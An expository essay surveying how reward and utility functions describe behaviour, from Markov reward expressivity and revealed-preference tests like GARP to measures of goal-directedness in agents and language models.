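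In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) imagine a designer who uses a reward function to give a task to a learner. The designer might define the task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of histories. They proved that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward function can express. They also gave efficient algorithms that find a suitable reward function or report that none exists.

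One of their examples has only two states and two actions. It could describe a robot that goes back and forth between a kitchen and a hall, and either works or rests in each room. Its owner is equally happy if it works in both rooms, rests only in the kitchen or rests only in the hall, but doesn't want it to rest in both.

Let the robot score k for working in the kitchen and k′ for resting there, and h and h′ for the same actions in the hall. For simplicity, count the score for one round trip. The three acceptable policies must score equally well:

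k + h = k′ + h = k + h′

The first equality gives k = k′ and the second gives h = h′. But then resting in both rooms scores k′ + h′, the same as the other three policies. So any reward of this kind that makes the three acceptable policies equally good makes the unacceptable one equally good too.

The owner could instead require only that every acceptable policy score higher than the unacceptable one. Giving one point for working and none for resting achieves this, because the acceptable policies score 2, 1 and 1 and the unacceptable one scores 0. But the robot would then always work in both rooms, even though its owner allows it to rest in one of them.

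Even this compromise fails if the owner wants the robot to rest in exactly one room. Now k′ + h and k + h′ must each be larger than both k + h and k′ + h′. But the two acceptable scores have the same total as the two unacceptable ones, k + k′ + h + h′, so the acceptable scores can't both be larger. A person could easily follow this instruction, but the reward function can't express it because what the robot should do in the hall depends on what it does in the kitchen.

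A more detailed description solves the problem. If the state records what the robot did in the last room, the owner can give it a point for doing the opposite in the next one. Another solution is to use more than one reward. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that several Markov rewards together can pick out any set of policies that don't involve chance. For the robot, one score could count the rooms where it works and another the rooms where it rests, and the owner could require at least one point on each. But the robot would then be meeting two minimum standards rather than maximising one utility function.

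### When a Markov reward is enough

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) think that defining goals by behaviour can leave too small a role for intelligence, because the agent only has to carry out the policy that defines its goal. They start instead from preferences over lotteries on histories, without reference to any particular environment.

If these preferences meet the four von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, a utility function u over histories represents them. We can then define a reward function by rewarding each step by the amount it adds to u, but calculating this reward may require remembering the whole history. Bowling and colleagues proved that a reward based only on the latest observation and action exists if and only if the preferences also meet a fifth condition, which they call temporal γ-indifference.

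Suppose the same step t comes before two possible continuations, A and B. Write tA for the history in which t happens and then A follows. The fifth condition requires that

u(tA) − u(tB) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)],

where γ(t) is a number from 0 to 1 that depends only on t. In other words, adding the same first step can shrink the difference between two continuations, but can't reverse their order. Rearranging the equation shows that u(tA) − γ(t)u(A) is the same for every continuation A. This fixed amount is the reward for step t, and γ(t) is the discount on everything that comes after it.

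A taste for variety breaks the fifth condition. Take the person who wants a jam sandwich after a peanut butter one, and suppose she also wants peanut butter after jam. If eating one sandwich first can't reverse her preference between the sandwiches that could come next, her first preference implies that she prefers jam to peanut butter when she eats only one sandwich. By the same reasoning, her second preference implies that she prefers peanut butter to jam. Her preferences can still meet the other four conditions, and they aren't irrational.

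We can give her a Markov reward if each observation includes the last sandwich she ate, because the reward can then depend on whether the next one is different. The more of the past an observation includes, the more goals a Markov reward can express. If each observation includes the whole past, every policy has a suitable reward, so requiring the reward to be Markov rules out no behaviour.

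## Measuring how far choices depart from utility maximisation

Economists avoid the trivial action-matching function by fixing the outcomes in advance. In the theory of consumer choice, an outcome is a bundle of goods, such as four sacks of coal and one tub of ice cream. The utility function can depend only on the bundle, not on the prices, the date or what else the shopper could have bought. A shopper's purchases can then be inconsistent with maximising any such function, and economists can measure how inconsistent they are.

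### Revealed preference and GARP

Even with the outcomes fixed, a utility function that gives every bundle the same number fits any purchases at all, because no bundle is ever better than the one the shopper took (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024, *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*). Economists therefore also require the function to be increasing, so that more of one good and no less of the others always means higher utility.

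If a shopper buys bundle x when bundle y would have cost no more, she reveals that x is at least as good for her as y. If y would have cost less, she reveals that x is strictly better, because she could have bought y plus a little extra and still chose x. The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) forbids any cycle of bundles in which each is revealed at least as good as the next and at least one is revealed strictly better than the next.

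Two purchases are enough to violate GARP. Suppose coal costs 2 and ice cream costs 1 in winter, and the prices swap in summer. A buyer purchases 4 units of coal and 1 of ice cream in winter, written (4,1), and (1,4) in summer.

| Season | Prices | Cost of (4,1) | Cost of (1,4) | Buyer takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | (2,1) | 9 | 6 | (4,1) |
| Summer | (1,2) | 6 | 9 | (1,4) |

Each time, she spends 9 when the other bundle would have cost 6. No increasing utility function fits both purchases, because it would have to rate (4,1) above (1,4) and also (1,4) above (4,1).

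This buyer seems sensible, since people want coal when it's cold. Like Maurice, she looks inconsistent only because the description of the outcomes leaves out her reason.

### Afriat's theorem

Anyone who maximises an increasing utility function obeys GARP. The economist Sydney Afriat proved the converse in 1967, that if a finite list of purchases obeys GARP, some increasing utility function fits all of them. Utility maximisation therefore implies nothing about such a list beyond GARP.

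The proof turns the question into one about numbers. For each purchase t, with prices pᵗ and bundle xᵗ, we look for a utility uᵗ and a positive number λᵗ, which we can think of as the value of an extra unit of money at the time. For every pair of purchases s and t, they must satisfy

uˢ ≤ uᵗ + λᵗ × (cost of xˢ at prices pᵗ − cost of xᵗ at prices pᵗ).

Another bundle can be better than the one she chose only if it would have cost more, and by no more than the extra money was worth. For the coal buyer, the two inequalities are u² ≤ u¹ − 3λ¹ and u¹ ≤ u² − 3λ². Adding them gives 0 ≤ −3(λ¹ + λ²), which is impossible when both λs are positive.

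A second buyer also spends 9 each time but takes (2,5) in winter and (5,2) in summer. Each bundle would have cost 12 in the other season, so neither purchase shows which bundle she prefers. Setting both u values to 0 and both λ values to 1 satisfies the inequalities. Afriat's construction then gives a utility function that ranks all bundles by their winter or summer cost, whichever is lower. Both of her bundles score 9 on this measure, and nothing she could have bought for 9 in either season scores higher.

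The constructed function is also continuous and concave, where concave roughly means that it never favours extremes over a mixture. As Dziewulski and colleagues explain, assuming continuity and concavity therefore has no testable consequences for a finite list of purchases. The same result means that many functions usually fit. The second buyer's purchases, for example, also fit functions that predict quite different purchases at new prices.

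### The efficiency index

Real purchase data break GARP very often, and a pass-or-fail test would treat a slip of a few pennies the same as the coal buyer's large reversal. Afriat's *critical cost efficiency index* measures how closely purchases satisfy GARP on a scale from 0 to 1. It does this by ignoring close comparisons. For a number e between 0 and 1, we count a purchase as evidence that the buyer likes the chosen bundle at least as much as another only if the other bundle would have cost at most e times what the buyer spent. The index is the highest e at which no contradictions remain (strictly, the least upper bound of such values).

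In each choice, the coal buyer spent 9 when the bundle she rejected would have cost 6, so the comparison counts only if 6 ≤ 9e, or e ≥ 2/3. If e is above 2/3, the two comparisons are strict and contradict each other. At exactly 2/3, they imply only that each bundle is at least as good as the other, which is consistent if the two are equally good, so her index is 2/3.

Her purchases can be rated by the function from the second buyer, the lower of a bundle's two seasonal costs. Both (4,1) and (1,4) rate 6. She spent 9 each time, but in either season she could have bought (2,2), which also rates 6, for 6, or (3,3), which rates 9, for the same 9. By this function she wasted a third of her money each time, and no increasing function brings the waste below a third on both purchases.

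*How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) describes several other ways to score the same failure. Houtman and Maks's measure is the largest number of purchases that are consistent with each other, which is 1 out of 2 here. Another measure is the amount of money a trader could extract from the customer. A trader could buy (4,1) in summer for 6 and sell it to her in winter for 9, then do the reverse with (1,4), and make 6 in all. A coal merchant who stores coal between seasons makes a profit in roughly the same way, so the trader's profit doesn't prove that the customer made a mistake.

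*Revealed Rationality* (2026) notes that the efficiency index can equal 1 even though the data violate GARP, if one of the comparisons involves two bundles that cost the same.

### Comparing people with random choosers

Passing a GARP test means little if someone choosing at random would also have passed. For example, if a shopper's income rises every year while prices stay the same, she can't break GARP whatever she spends it on, because she could never have afforded a later bundle in an earlier year.

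Even the coal buyer's test is easy to pass. Suppose a random chooser spends 9 each season and is equally likely to choose any point on the budget line. Her two purchases conflict only if she buys more than 3 units of coal in winter and more than 3 units of ice cream in summer. The most she can afford in each case is 4.5 units, so each has a 1/3 chance, and she fails the test one time in nine.

In 1987 the economist Stephen Bronars proposed checking for this by simulating random choosers facing the same budgets and counting how many fail. If nearly all fail, a person who passes has probably not done so by luck.

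In *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014), Choi, Kariv and colleagues applied the test to 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. Each person made 25 decisions online, dividing points between two accounts by choosing a spot on a budget line. The line's slope set how many points in one account they had to give up for a point in the other, and the computer drew a new line at random each time. At the end, it picked one decision and one of the two accounts, with equal chances, and paid out that account's points at four to the euro.

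The average efficiency index was 0.881, meaning that budgets had to shrink by about 12 per cent on average to remove the contradictions. Only 269 people, or 22.8 per cent, had no violations. Choi and colleagues also simulated 25,000 random choosers, all of whom violated GARP. Their average index was 0.659, so a score of 0.66 indicates no more consistency than random choice, even though it looks moderate on the raw scale. Measured from that baseline, the average person was about two thirds of the way from random choice to perfect consistency. More than half of the people scored above 0.925, compared with about 5 per cent of the random choosers.

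People with more education or higher incomes scored a little higher, and people over 65 scored lower (0.843) than people under 35 (0.920). The scores also seem to reflect more than behaviour in the experiment, since households whose main financial decision-maker scored one standard deviation higher had 15 to 19 per cent more wealth, after adjusting for income, education and other characteristics. This is only a correlation, though adding further controls changed it little.

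Someone can choose badly and still get a high score. A person who puts every point in the blue account maximises a simple utility function, the number of blue points, and scores a perfect 1. But the accounts are equally likely to pay out, so whenever red points are cheaper, that person could have had the same chance of a larger prize by choosing red. To catch this, Choi and colleagues added a mirror image of each person's choices, with the colours swapped, and scored the two sets together. The average score fell from 0.881 to 0.733. Adding the mirror image means treating 40 blue and 20 red points as the same outcome as 20 blue and 40 red, so this score also depends on how we describe outcomes.

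We also can't tell from the index why someone was inconsistent. They might have clicked in the wrong place, used a rule of thumb, or cared about something that changed between rounds. Researchers have given the same test to language models, as in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023), and low scores there are equally hard to interpret.

### Cycles or noise?

Tversky's experiment with five gambles is the best-known evidence that people have circular preferences. He offered each subject every pair of gambles many times, because people often change their answer when they see the same pair again. He then counted a subject as preferring A to B if they chose A at least half the time, and looked for circles among these preferences.

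But such a circle can appear even if the person has a consistent ranking at every moment. Suppose someone's ranking changes with their mood, and they hold each of three rankings a third of the time.

| Mood | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C |
| 2 | B, C, A |
| 3 | C, A, B |

An agent with three equally frequent moods chooses A over B in moods 1 and 3, B over C in moods 1 and 2, and C over A in moods 2 and 3. The agent makes each of these choices two-thirds of the time, so the majority choices form a cycle, even though the choices within any single mood do not.

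A better test adds up how often someone chooses A over B, B over C and C over A. A consistent ranking can include at most two of these three preferences, so the frequencies for someone who switches between consistent rankings can't total more than 2. The shifting chooser's total is exactly 2. Someone who made each of the three choices 90 per cent of the time would have a total of 2.7, which no mixture of consistent rankings could explain.

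Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober used models of this kind in *Transitivity of preferences* (2011) to re-examine Tversky's data and data from more than 20 other studies of people and animals. They found that many of these studies, although designed to produce circular choices, yielded data consistent with shifting but orderly rankings. Early replications supported Tversky's original result, according to Ranyard and Taylor in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, but *Risky decision making* lists three later studies, published between 2007 and 2012, that did not find his pattern.

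This weakens the case that circular preferences are common, but it doesn't show that people have rankings that shift from moment to moment. A model that allows any mixture of rankings can fit many patterns of choice. With three options, three frequencies picked at random would fit some mixture two thirds of the time. The test is stricter with more options, because every trio has to meet the limit, but a pass is still weaker evidence for the model than it would be for a single fixed ranking.

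### How much a theory captures and how much it rules out

Economists can judge any theory of choice by how well it fits what people do and how well it would have fitted if they had chosen differently. Two measures quantify this.

The first is *completeness*, from Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*. Raw accuracy is hard to interpret, because some things are harder to predict than others. Being right 55 per cent of the time would be impressive for share prices and terrible for the motion of the planets. Completeness therefore compares a theory with a naive rule and with the best prediction anyone could make from the same information:

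completeness = (naive error − theory's error) ÷ (naive error − best possible error).

A lookup table achieves the lowest possible error by recording the average response to each question and using it to predict how new people will respond.

In one application, people said what certain sum of money they would value as much as a given gamble. The naive rule, which predicts the gamble's average payout, had a squared error of 98.32, and the lookup table had an error of 61.87. Prospect theory, which Tversky and Daniel Kahneman developed, allows for people giving too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. A version with three adjustable numbers had an error of 63.75. This is 34.57 lower than the naive rule's error, while the lookup table's is 36.45 lower, so the version's completeness is 34.57 ÷ 36.45, or about 0.95.

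This close fit may only show that a theory with three adjustable numbers can fit almost anything. To test this, Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, generated 100 random sets of responses in which a clearly better gamble was never valued below a worse one. They fitted the theory to each set and divided its error by the naive rule's error. The average of this ratio is the theory's *restrictiveness*. A theory that fits every set perfectly scores 0, and one that does no better than the naive rule scores 1.

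| Theory | Adjustable numbers | Completeness | Restrictiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 1 | 0.18 | 0.81 |
| Prospect theory, probability weights only | 2 | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Prospect theory, full version | 3 | 0.95 | 0.29 |

The full version of prospect theory removes 71 per cent of the naive error even on invented data, so flexibility accounts for much of its success. Dropping the parameter for how the value of money levels off lowers completeness by only 0.04 and makes the theory far more restrictive. The one-parameter version of expected utility rules out many patterns of choice, including many that people actually make.

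The lookup table has a completeness of 1 and a restrictiveness of 0, since it can record any responses. An action-matching function has the same values.

Both measures let the analyst choose the theory's adjustable numbers after seeing the data. Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, instead drew them from the range that earlier research considers plausible. On the same kind of gambles, prospect theory kept 66 per cent of the completeness it had when fitted to the data, and expected utility kept 85 per cent. A theory of disappointment, like the one Allais's defenders need, kept only 3 per cent. The formulas alone excluded little conceivable behaviour, but the plausible ranges excluded most of the rest. So a flexible utility function can still make risky predictions if researchers commit to its numbers beforehand.

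### Agents with several rankings

If one ranking doesn't fit an agent's choices, we could model the agent as having several and using different ones on different occasions. In an old example from Luce and Raiffa, a diner chooses chicken when the menu offers only chicken and steak, but steak when it also offers frog's legs. Two rankings explain these choices, one for restaurants that serve frog's legs and one for those that don't. This is a good explanation because a kitchen that can cook frog's legs can probably cook a steak well.

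Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, considered an agent that picks one item from every possible menu drawn from N items. In their definition, a set of rankings explains these choices if each pick comes top of its menu in at least one of the rankings. They proved that N − 1 rankings are always enough to explain the agent's choices.

To prove this, let b be an item that the agent passes over when all N are on offer. For each other item, write a ranking with that item first and b second. If the agent picks anything other than b, the ranking headed by that pick explains the choice. If it picks b, some other item must be missing from the menu, and the ranking headed by that missing item explains the choice because b is the best item left.

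Suppose an agent picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, and picks A when all three are available. Two rankings, neither of which puts B first, explain these choices. The ranking A, B, C explains every choice except C over A, which the ranking C, B, A explains.

Kalai and colleagues suggested that an explanation is more informative when it uses fewer rankings, but admitted that this is a crude measure. A guest who always takes the second-largest slice follows a simple rule, but explaining the guest's choices requires two rankings for four slices, three for eight and four for sixteen. Explaining the choices of a voter who always picks the middle candidate on a left-to-right scale requires more than 40 rankings for 100 candidates. They also proved that as the number of options, N, grows, the share of possible choice patterns that can be explained with fewer than N − 1 rankings shrinks towards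 zero.

The agent could also accept a swap only if every ranking favours it, in which case no series of swaps could bring it back to where it started with less money. In Kalai and colleagues' model, however, a single ranking decides each choice, and it can be any of the agent's rankings, so the model rules out very little. An agent with three items has 24 possible patterns of choice, counting the three pairs and the full menu. A single known ranking allows one of them. The circular chooser's two rankings allow 16, because they order every pair in opposite ways and rule out only picking B from all three. Adding a third ranking with B at the top allows all 24, and we can't say which ranking the agent used until it has chosen.

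## When a utility function predicts better than a description of the behaviour

A ranking of twenty items is much shorter than a list of every choice between two of them, and the saving grows with the number of items. For N items, the list needs N(N − 1)/2 entries. Shah pointed out that N numbers, one for each item, are enough to describe an agent with consistent preferences. For 100 items, that means 100 numbers instead of 4,950 entries. The same 100 numbers also determine every choice between lotteries over the items, and because there are infinitely many such lotteries, the saving has no limit.

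A utility function also predicts choices that nobody has observed. Fewer than 600 well-chosen comparisons are enough to rank 100 items, and the ranking predicts the choices between the other 4,300 or so pairs. If those predictions fail, we learn that the agent has no such ranking.

The action-matching function saves nothing and predicts nothing new, because it needs a separate number for every entry in the list.

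### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought we are justified in saying a system has beliefs and desires when doing so helps us predict it. He called this way of predicting the *intentional stance*. We treat the system as a rational agent with certain beliefs and desires, and work out what such an agent would do. The alternative is the *physical stance*, in which we predict from the laws of physics and what the system is made of.

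*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three cases based on Dennett's. Newton's laws explain why a thrown stone follows a parabola, but "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't. The Go program AlphaGo contains a network that picks strong moves without searching ahead. A mechanical description of this network would be mostly a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and informative. A thermostat falls in between. "Heat the room when it's too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally short and predict the same thing.

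Ronny Fernandez used a similar idea to answer Shah in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*. Fernandez agreed that anything can be modelled as a maximiser, but argued that being *worth* modelling as one is a much stronger property. A maximiser model might be worth using because it lets us predict behaviour with less work. We could predict a chess program's next move by working through its code on paper, but looking for a move that would help it win is far quicker, even if we are sometimes wrong.

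A maximiser model might also be worth using if it is shorter than a description of the behaviour. For the twitching robot, it is longer. A program that prints "twitch" over and over predicts the robot just as well as one that models the whole world and picks whichever movement has a utility of 1. Fernandez compares the longer program to explaining an event by saying that the lady down the street is a witch and she did it.

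Shah replied that this doesn't show that a system is dangerous. For many people, the best available model of a laptop is that it is pursuing some goal, but they needn't worry that it will take over the world. The objection works against the first version of Fernandez's test, which depends on what the observer knows and can calculate. Program length doesn't depend on the observer, but it does depend on the programming language. Switching languages changes all the lengths by at most a fixed amount, which could decide the result for something as simple as a thermostat.

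Another commenter argued that to find out whether a maximiser model fits an AI system best, we would have to work out how the system behaves and compare that with the behaviour of many possible maximisers. By then, we could probably have checked directly for whatever behaviour worried us.

### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues turn the choice between stances into a probability. They call a system a *device* if we describe it by a rule from inputs to outputs, and an *agent* if we describe it by a goal and let the best actions follow from that. If both are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

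P(agent | behaviour) = M_g ÷ (M_g + M_d).

M_g is the probability of the observed behaviour if the system is an agent, averaged over all the goals we are considering. M_d is the corresponding probability if the system is a device, averaged over all the rules. In the most general version, both averages give more weight to goals or rules with shorter descriptions, as in Solomonoff induction.

Suppose a mouse starts in the middle of three squares in a row. There is cheese on the left or the right, and the mouse can smell which. We watch ten runs, five with the cheese on each side. Modelled as a device, the mouse has one unknown chance of going left when the smell comes from the left, and another when it comes from the right. Modelled as an agent, it wants the cheese and has a single unknown chance of heading for it. If every value of an unknown chance is equally likely beforehand, the probability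 of seeing a particular response n times in a row is 1/(n + 1).

| Mouse | If an agent | If a device | P(agent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheese | 1/11 | 1/6 × 1/6 = 1/36 | 0.77 |
| Always goes away from it | 1/11 | 1/36 | 0.77 |
| Always goes left | 1/2,772 | 1/36 | 0.01 |
| Moves at random | 1/2,772 | 1/3,600 | 0.57 |

The table's figures for the random mouse apply if it reached the cheese three times out of five on one side and twice out of five on the other. Treating each move as a coin toss would give these ten moves a probability of 1/1,024, which is higher than either explanation gives them.

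The mouse that avoids the cheese does as well as the one that seeks it, because the unknown chance of heading for the cheese can be zero. We can describe this mouse just as briefly by saying that it wants to avoid the cheese.

A probability of 0.77 is weak evidence, but the device needed only two entries to describe the mouse. Suppose we put the mouse in ten different situations, five times each, and it always takes whichever of two paths leads to the cheese. Under the agent explanation, the probability of this is 1/51. The device explanation needs a separate entry for each situation, so under that explanation the probability is (1/6)^10, or about one in 60 million. The odds in favour of an agent are now over a million to one, which is Shah's saving expressed in terms of probability.

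Orseau and colleagues tested their method on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. An agent headed for one of the balloons, with some errors, while a device reacted only to its last move and whatever was in front of it, which still allows more than 10^14 rules. The numbers below are the negative natural logarithm of each probability, so lower is better.

| Behaviour | Device | Agent |
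|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turns when it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Takes 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

A simple reaction explains the path of the wall-following triangle far better than a desire to avoid the walls does. The triangle that took nearly twice as many steps as it needed still counts as an agent, at odds of about 100,000 to 1. The odds for the efficient triangle are only about 900 to 1, because its shorter path gave less evidence. So the odds measure how sure we should be that a system is an agent, not how good an agent it is.

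### How much better than chance?

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much better a utility function predicts an agent's actions than random guessing does. They use a form of noisy rationality, which assumes that the agent chooses better options more often. In situation s, the predicted chance of action d is

P_β(d | s) = exp(β × E[U | d, s]) ÷ the sum of exp(β × E[U | d′, s]) over all available actions d′.

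E[U | d, s] is the expected utility of the action, and β sets how closely the agent follows the utility function. At β = 0, the agent acts at random. As β grows, it picks the best action more reliably, and when β is very negative, it reliably picks the worst. For each expected utility an agent could achieve, this formula gives the most random policy that achieves it, so it adds as few assumptions as possible about the agent's behaviour.

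With n available actions, a random guess gives each one a probability of 1/n. The score for a single decision is the average improvement over that guess, in logarithms, using whichever β predicts best:

MEG = max over β of the average of [log P_β(d | s) − log(1/n)].

MEG stands for "maximum entropy goal-directedness". When an agent makes several decisions, MEG adds the improvements together, and each action's value includes what the agent can expect later.

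Suppose a mouse heads for the cheese 80 per cent of the time, and getting the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it −1. With β set to log 2, the model predicts exactly this rate. The average log probability of the mouse's moves is then 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. Predicting a 50 per cent chance of each move would give log 0.5 = −0.69, so the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that never misses scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that chooses at random scores 0.

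A mouse that always moves away from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues say we could make the score negative for any agent that does worse than chance. They leave it positive because it is meant to show how unlikely the agent's results are to be an accident, and a mouse is unlikely to avoid the cheese every time by accident.

The score also depends on what the utility function is allowed to be about. So far, it has assigned numbers to getting or missing the cheese. We could instead let it assign numbers to the square where the mouse ends up, or to every combination of the cheese's side and the mouse's side. Using the best utility function of each kind gives these scores:

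| Mouse | Getting the cheese | The mouse's square | Both sides together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheese | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Always goes away from it | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Always goes left | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Goes to the cheese 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Moves at random | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The mouse that always goes left seems to have no goal in the first column and a clear one in the second. In the last column, every mouse with a definite rule gets the maximum score, because the outcomes are detailed enough to write an action-matching function. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by letting us leave the agent's own actions out of the outcomes. They add that it wouldn't be very insightful to measure how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces, since that text is its action.

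They also tested the score on a windy grid with a cliff, where an agent had to reach a goal in the far corner. When the goal covered one square, an agent with the best possible policy scored 37.8 for the utility function it was maximising. When the goal covered four squares, the score fell to 18.9, because many more policies do well at an easy task. But when a neural network was used to find the utility function that predicted best, the score stayed between 32 and 36. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so a function that rewarded only those squares predicted its moves better than the one it was maximising, which shows that a utility function can predict an agent's behaviour well without describing what the agent wants.

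MacDermott and colleagues also proved that if an agent's actions can affect next week only through their effects on tomorrow, the agent must score at least as high for some utility function about tomorrow as for any about next week. This helps us detect long-term goals, since we can look for evidence sooner. But we can't tell from the score whether the agent cares about tomorrow for its own sake or only as a means to affecting next week.

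### Which goals and which environments?

A thermostat gets the maximum score from MacDermott and colleagues' formula. If heating is always the best action when the room is cold, and not heating is always best when it's warm, a thermostat that works properly scores 0.69 for every decision. After 100 decisions its total is 69, well above the 37.8 that the agent on the windy grid scored. The formula compares a utility function only with random guessing, so the score is no lower when a simple rule predicts the behaviour equally well. Orseau and colleagues' method compares the utility function with such a rule, and for a thermostat the two would score about the same.

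But the method's result depends on which agents and devices we include. In one test, the triangle set off towards one balloon, then changed course and went to another. When agents had to keep the same goal throughout, the device explanation scored much better, at 64.5 against 92.1 (lower is better). When agents could occasionally switch goals, the agent explanation's score improved to 30.3, which beat the device explanation by an even larger margin.

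We could try to avoid such choices by including every possible computer program as a device. But some of those programs work out the best way to reach a goal, so we can turn any description of an agent into a description of a device by adding a fixed number of bits. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising devices for the time they take to compute. If agents aren't penalised for the time they spend planning, though, almost everything may start to look like an agent, so they propose a heavier penalty on complicated goals. None of these rules is obviously right, but the choice matters most in close cases, and no reasonable rule would make a falling stone look like an agent.

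Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and argue that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. Some of their examples don't seem to be a problem for MacDermott and colleagues' formula. In one, a mouse is in a grid with no cheese. In another, a mouse ends up in a black hole whichever way it goes. They say that in both cases wandering at random looks the same as pursuing the goal. Every policy has the same expected utility in these cases, so the formula scores them all 0, which seems right.

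Their objection about the detail of goals is stronger. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, cheese it can eat now, or just anything that stops its hunger. All of these goals predict the same moves in the original grid, so they get the same score. We can separate some of them by swapping the cheese for something else, but our tests will never distinguish every possible goal. Adding a second mouse makes the problem even harder, because a mouse that sees the other walk away from the cheese has to decide whether the other is bluffing or just has a poor sense of smell, and the calculations quickly become unmanageable.

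This shows that a score means little unless we say which goals and environments it covers. Coherence has the same limitation, but economists still run useful consistency tests once they have specified the outcomes. A more serious worry is that a score from one environment may not hold in another. MacDermott and colleagues note that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves differ and lead them to spend their time in different places. We have to test a utility function in a new environment to find out whether it still predicts behaviour there.

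### Goal-directedness in language models

A language model that does badly at a task may not be trying hard, or it may not be able to do any better. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by first testing the skills that a task requires. They then define

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of its skills − random result).

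One task was to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The model could measure each block any number of times, but every measurement was slightly off. Suppose random towers average 15 cm, a model's skill at estimating heights should get it to 17 cm, and it actually builds towers of 16 cm. Its score is (16 − 15) ÷ (17 − 15) = 0.5.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in early 2025, and most scored below 1 on at least some tasks. All eight measured each block fewer times when they had to build something than when they only had to estimate a height. The models ranked in roughly the same order on each task, which suggests that the score reflects something stable about each model. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only a little. But the score measures only how well a model pursues the goal in the prompt. Developers may also have trained these models to finish quickly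 or keep their answers short, and a model that stops measuring early may be serving one of those goals well.

Mistaken beliefs can also make an agent look less goal-directed than it is. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the model GPT-OSS-20B navigate grids of different sizes. It made more mistakes on larger grids and on those with more walls, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. They then trained a separate network to reconstruct the model's picture of the grid from its internal activity. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were the best available on the reconstructed one. Some of these matches may be due to chance, since two of the four possible moves often lead towards the goal. Changing the internal activity didn't reliably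 change the model's moves, so it's not clear that this picture was guiding them.

False beliefs don't explain everything the model did. When Arghal and colleagues added a key that opened nothing, the model picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its mistaken moves were towards the key. A utility function that values only reaching the goal would not predict this. One that also gives the key a small value would predict it better, but we would then have to decide whether the model has a preference for keys or has just learned from games that they are usually useful.

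No utility function can predict mistakes that are truly random. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) gave language models the same task at least 30 times to estimate how much of their error is random. They define *error-incoherence* as variance divided by total error. It is 0 if a model gives the same wrong answer every time (all bias) and 1 if its answers scatter around the right one (all variance).

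On science questions, coding tasks and multiple-choice questions about AI safety, error-incoherence rose as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, but difficulty doesn't fully explain the rise, because it also appeared when Hägele and colleagues compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The effect of model size was mixed. In one family of models, the larger ones made fewer errors overall, and their errors became more consistent on easy questions but not on the hardest. A noisily rational model can predict how often such errors will happen, but not which one will come next. Most of these tasks had a known right answer, so the results are weaker evidence of how a model would behave if it had a stable goal of its own.

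*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) provides the best evidence that part of an expected utility model carries over to new situations. Smolin and Wilder gave language models cases with an uncertain answer, such as whether a certain player in the party game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf. For each case, they asked for 16 responses, including probabilities, yes-or-no decisions and bets. They then tried to predict some responses from the others using a single number, the language model's degree of belief.

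An expected utility maximiser should accept a bet that wins r points or loses one whenever its degree of belief is above 1/(r + 1). At r = 2, the threshold is one third. Smolin and Wilder presented the same choice in three ways: as a bet, as a probability threshold, and as a pair of costs for the two kinds of mistake. If z is the degree of belief and τ is the threshold, their formula for the chance that the model says yes is

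logit P(yes) = α + β × [logit(z) − logit(τ)],

where logit(p) means log(p ÷ (1 − p)), and α and β are the same for all three presentations.

They fitted the formula to two of the presentations and tested it on the third. They also fitted it to two subjects, such as Werewolf and screening for kidney disease, and tested it on another. For the most capable models, it still separated yes answers from no answers almost perfectly and explained roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the variation. It did much worse for weaker models, which often said yes only at a higher level of confidence when the choice was presented as a bet.

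Here, one number replaces 16 responses and predicts responses to new kinds of question, which an action-matching function can't do. But Smolin and Wilder tested beliefs rather than utilities. The prompts often stated the payoffs, so the results don't show whether the models have stable preferences of their own.

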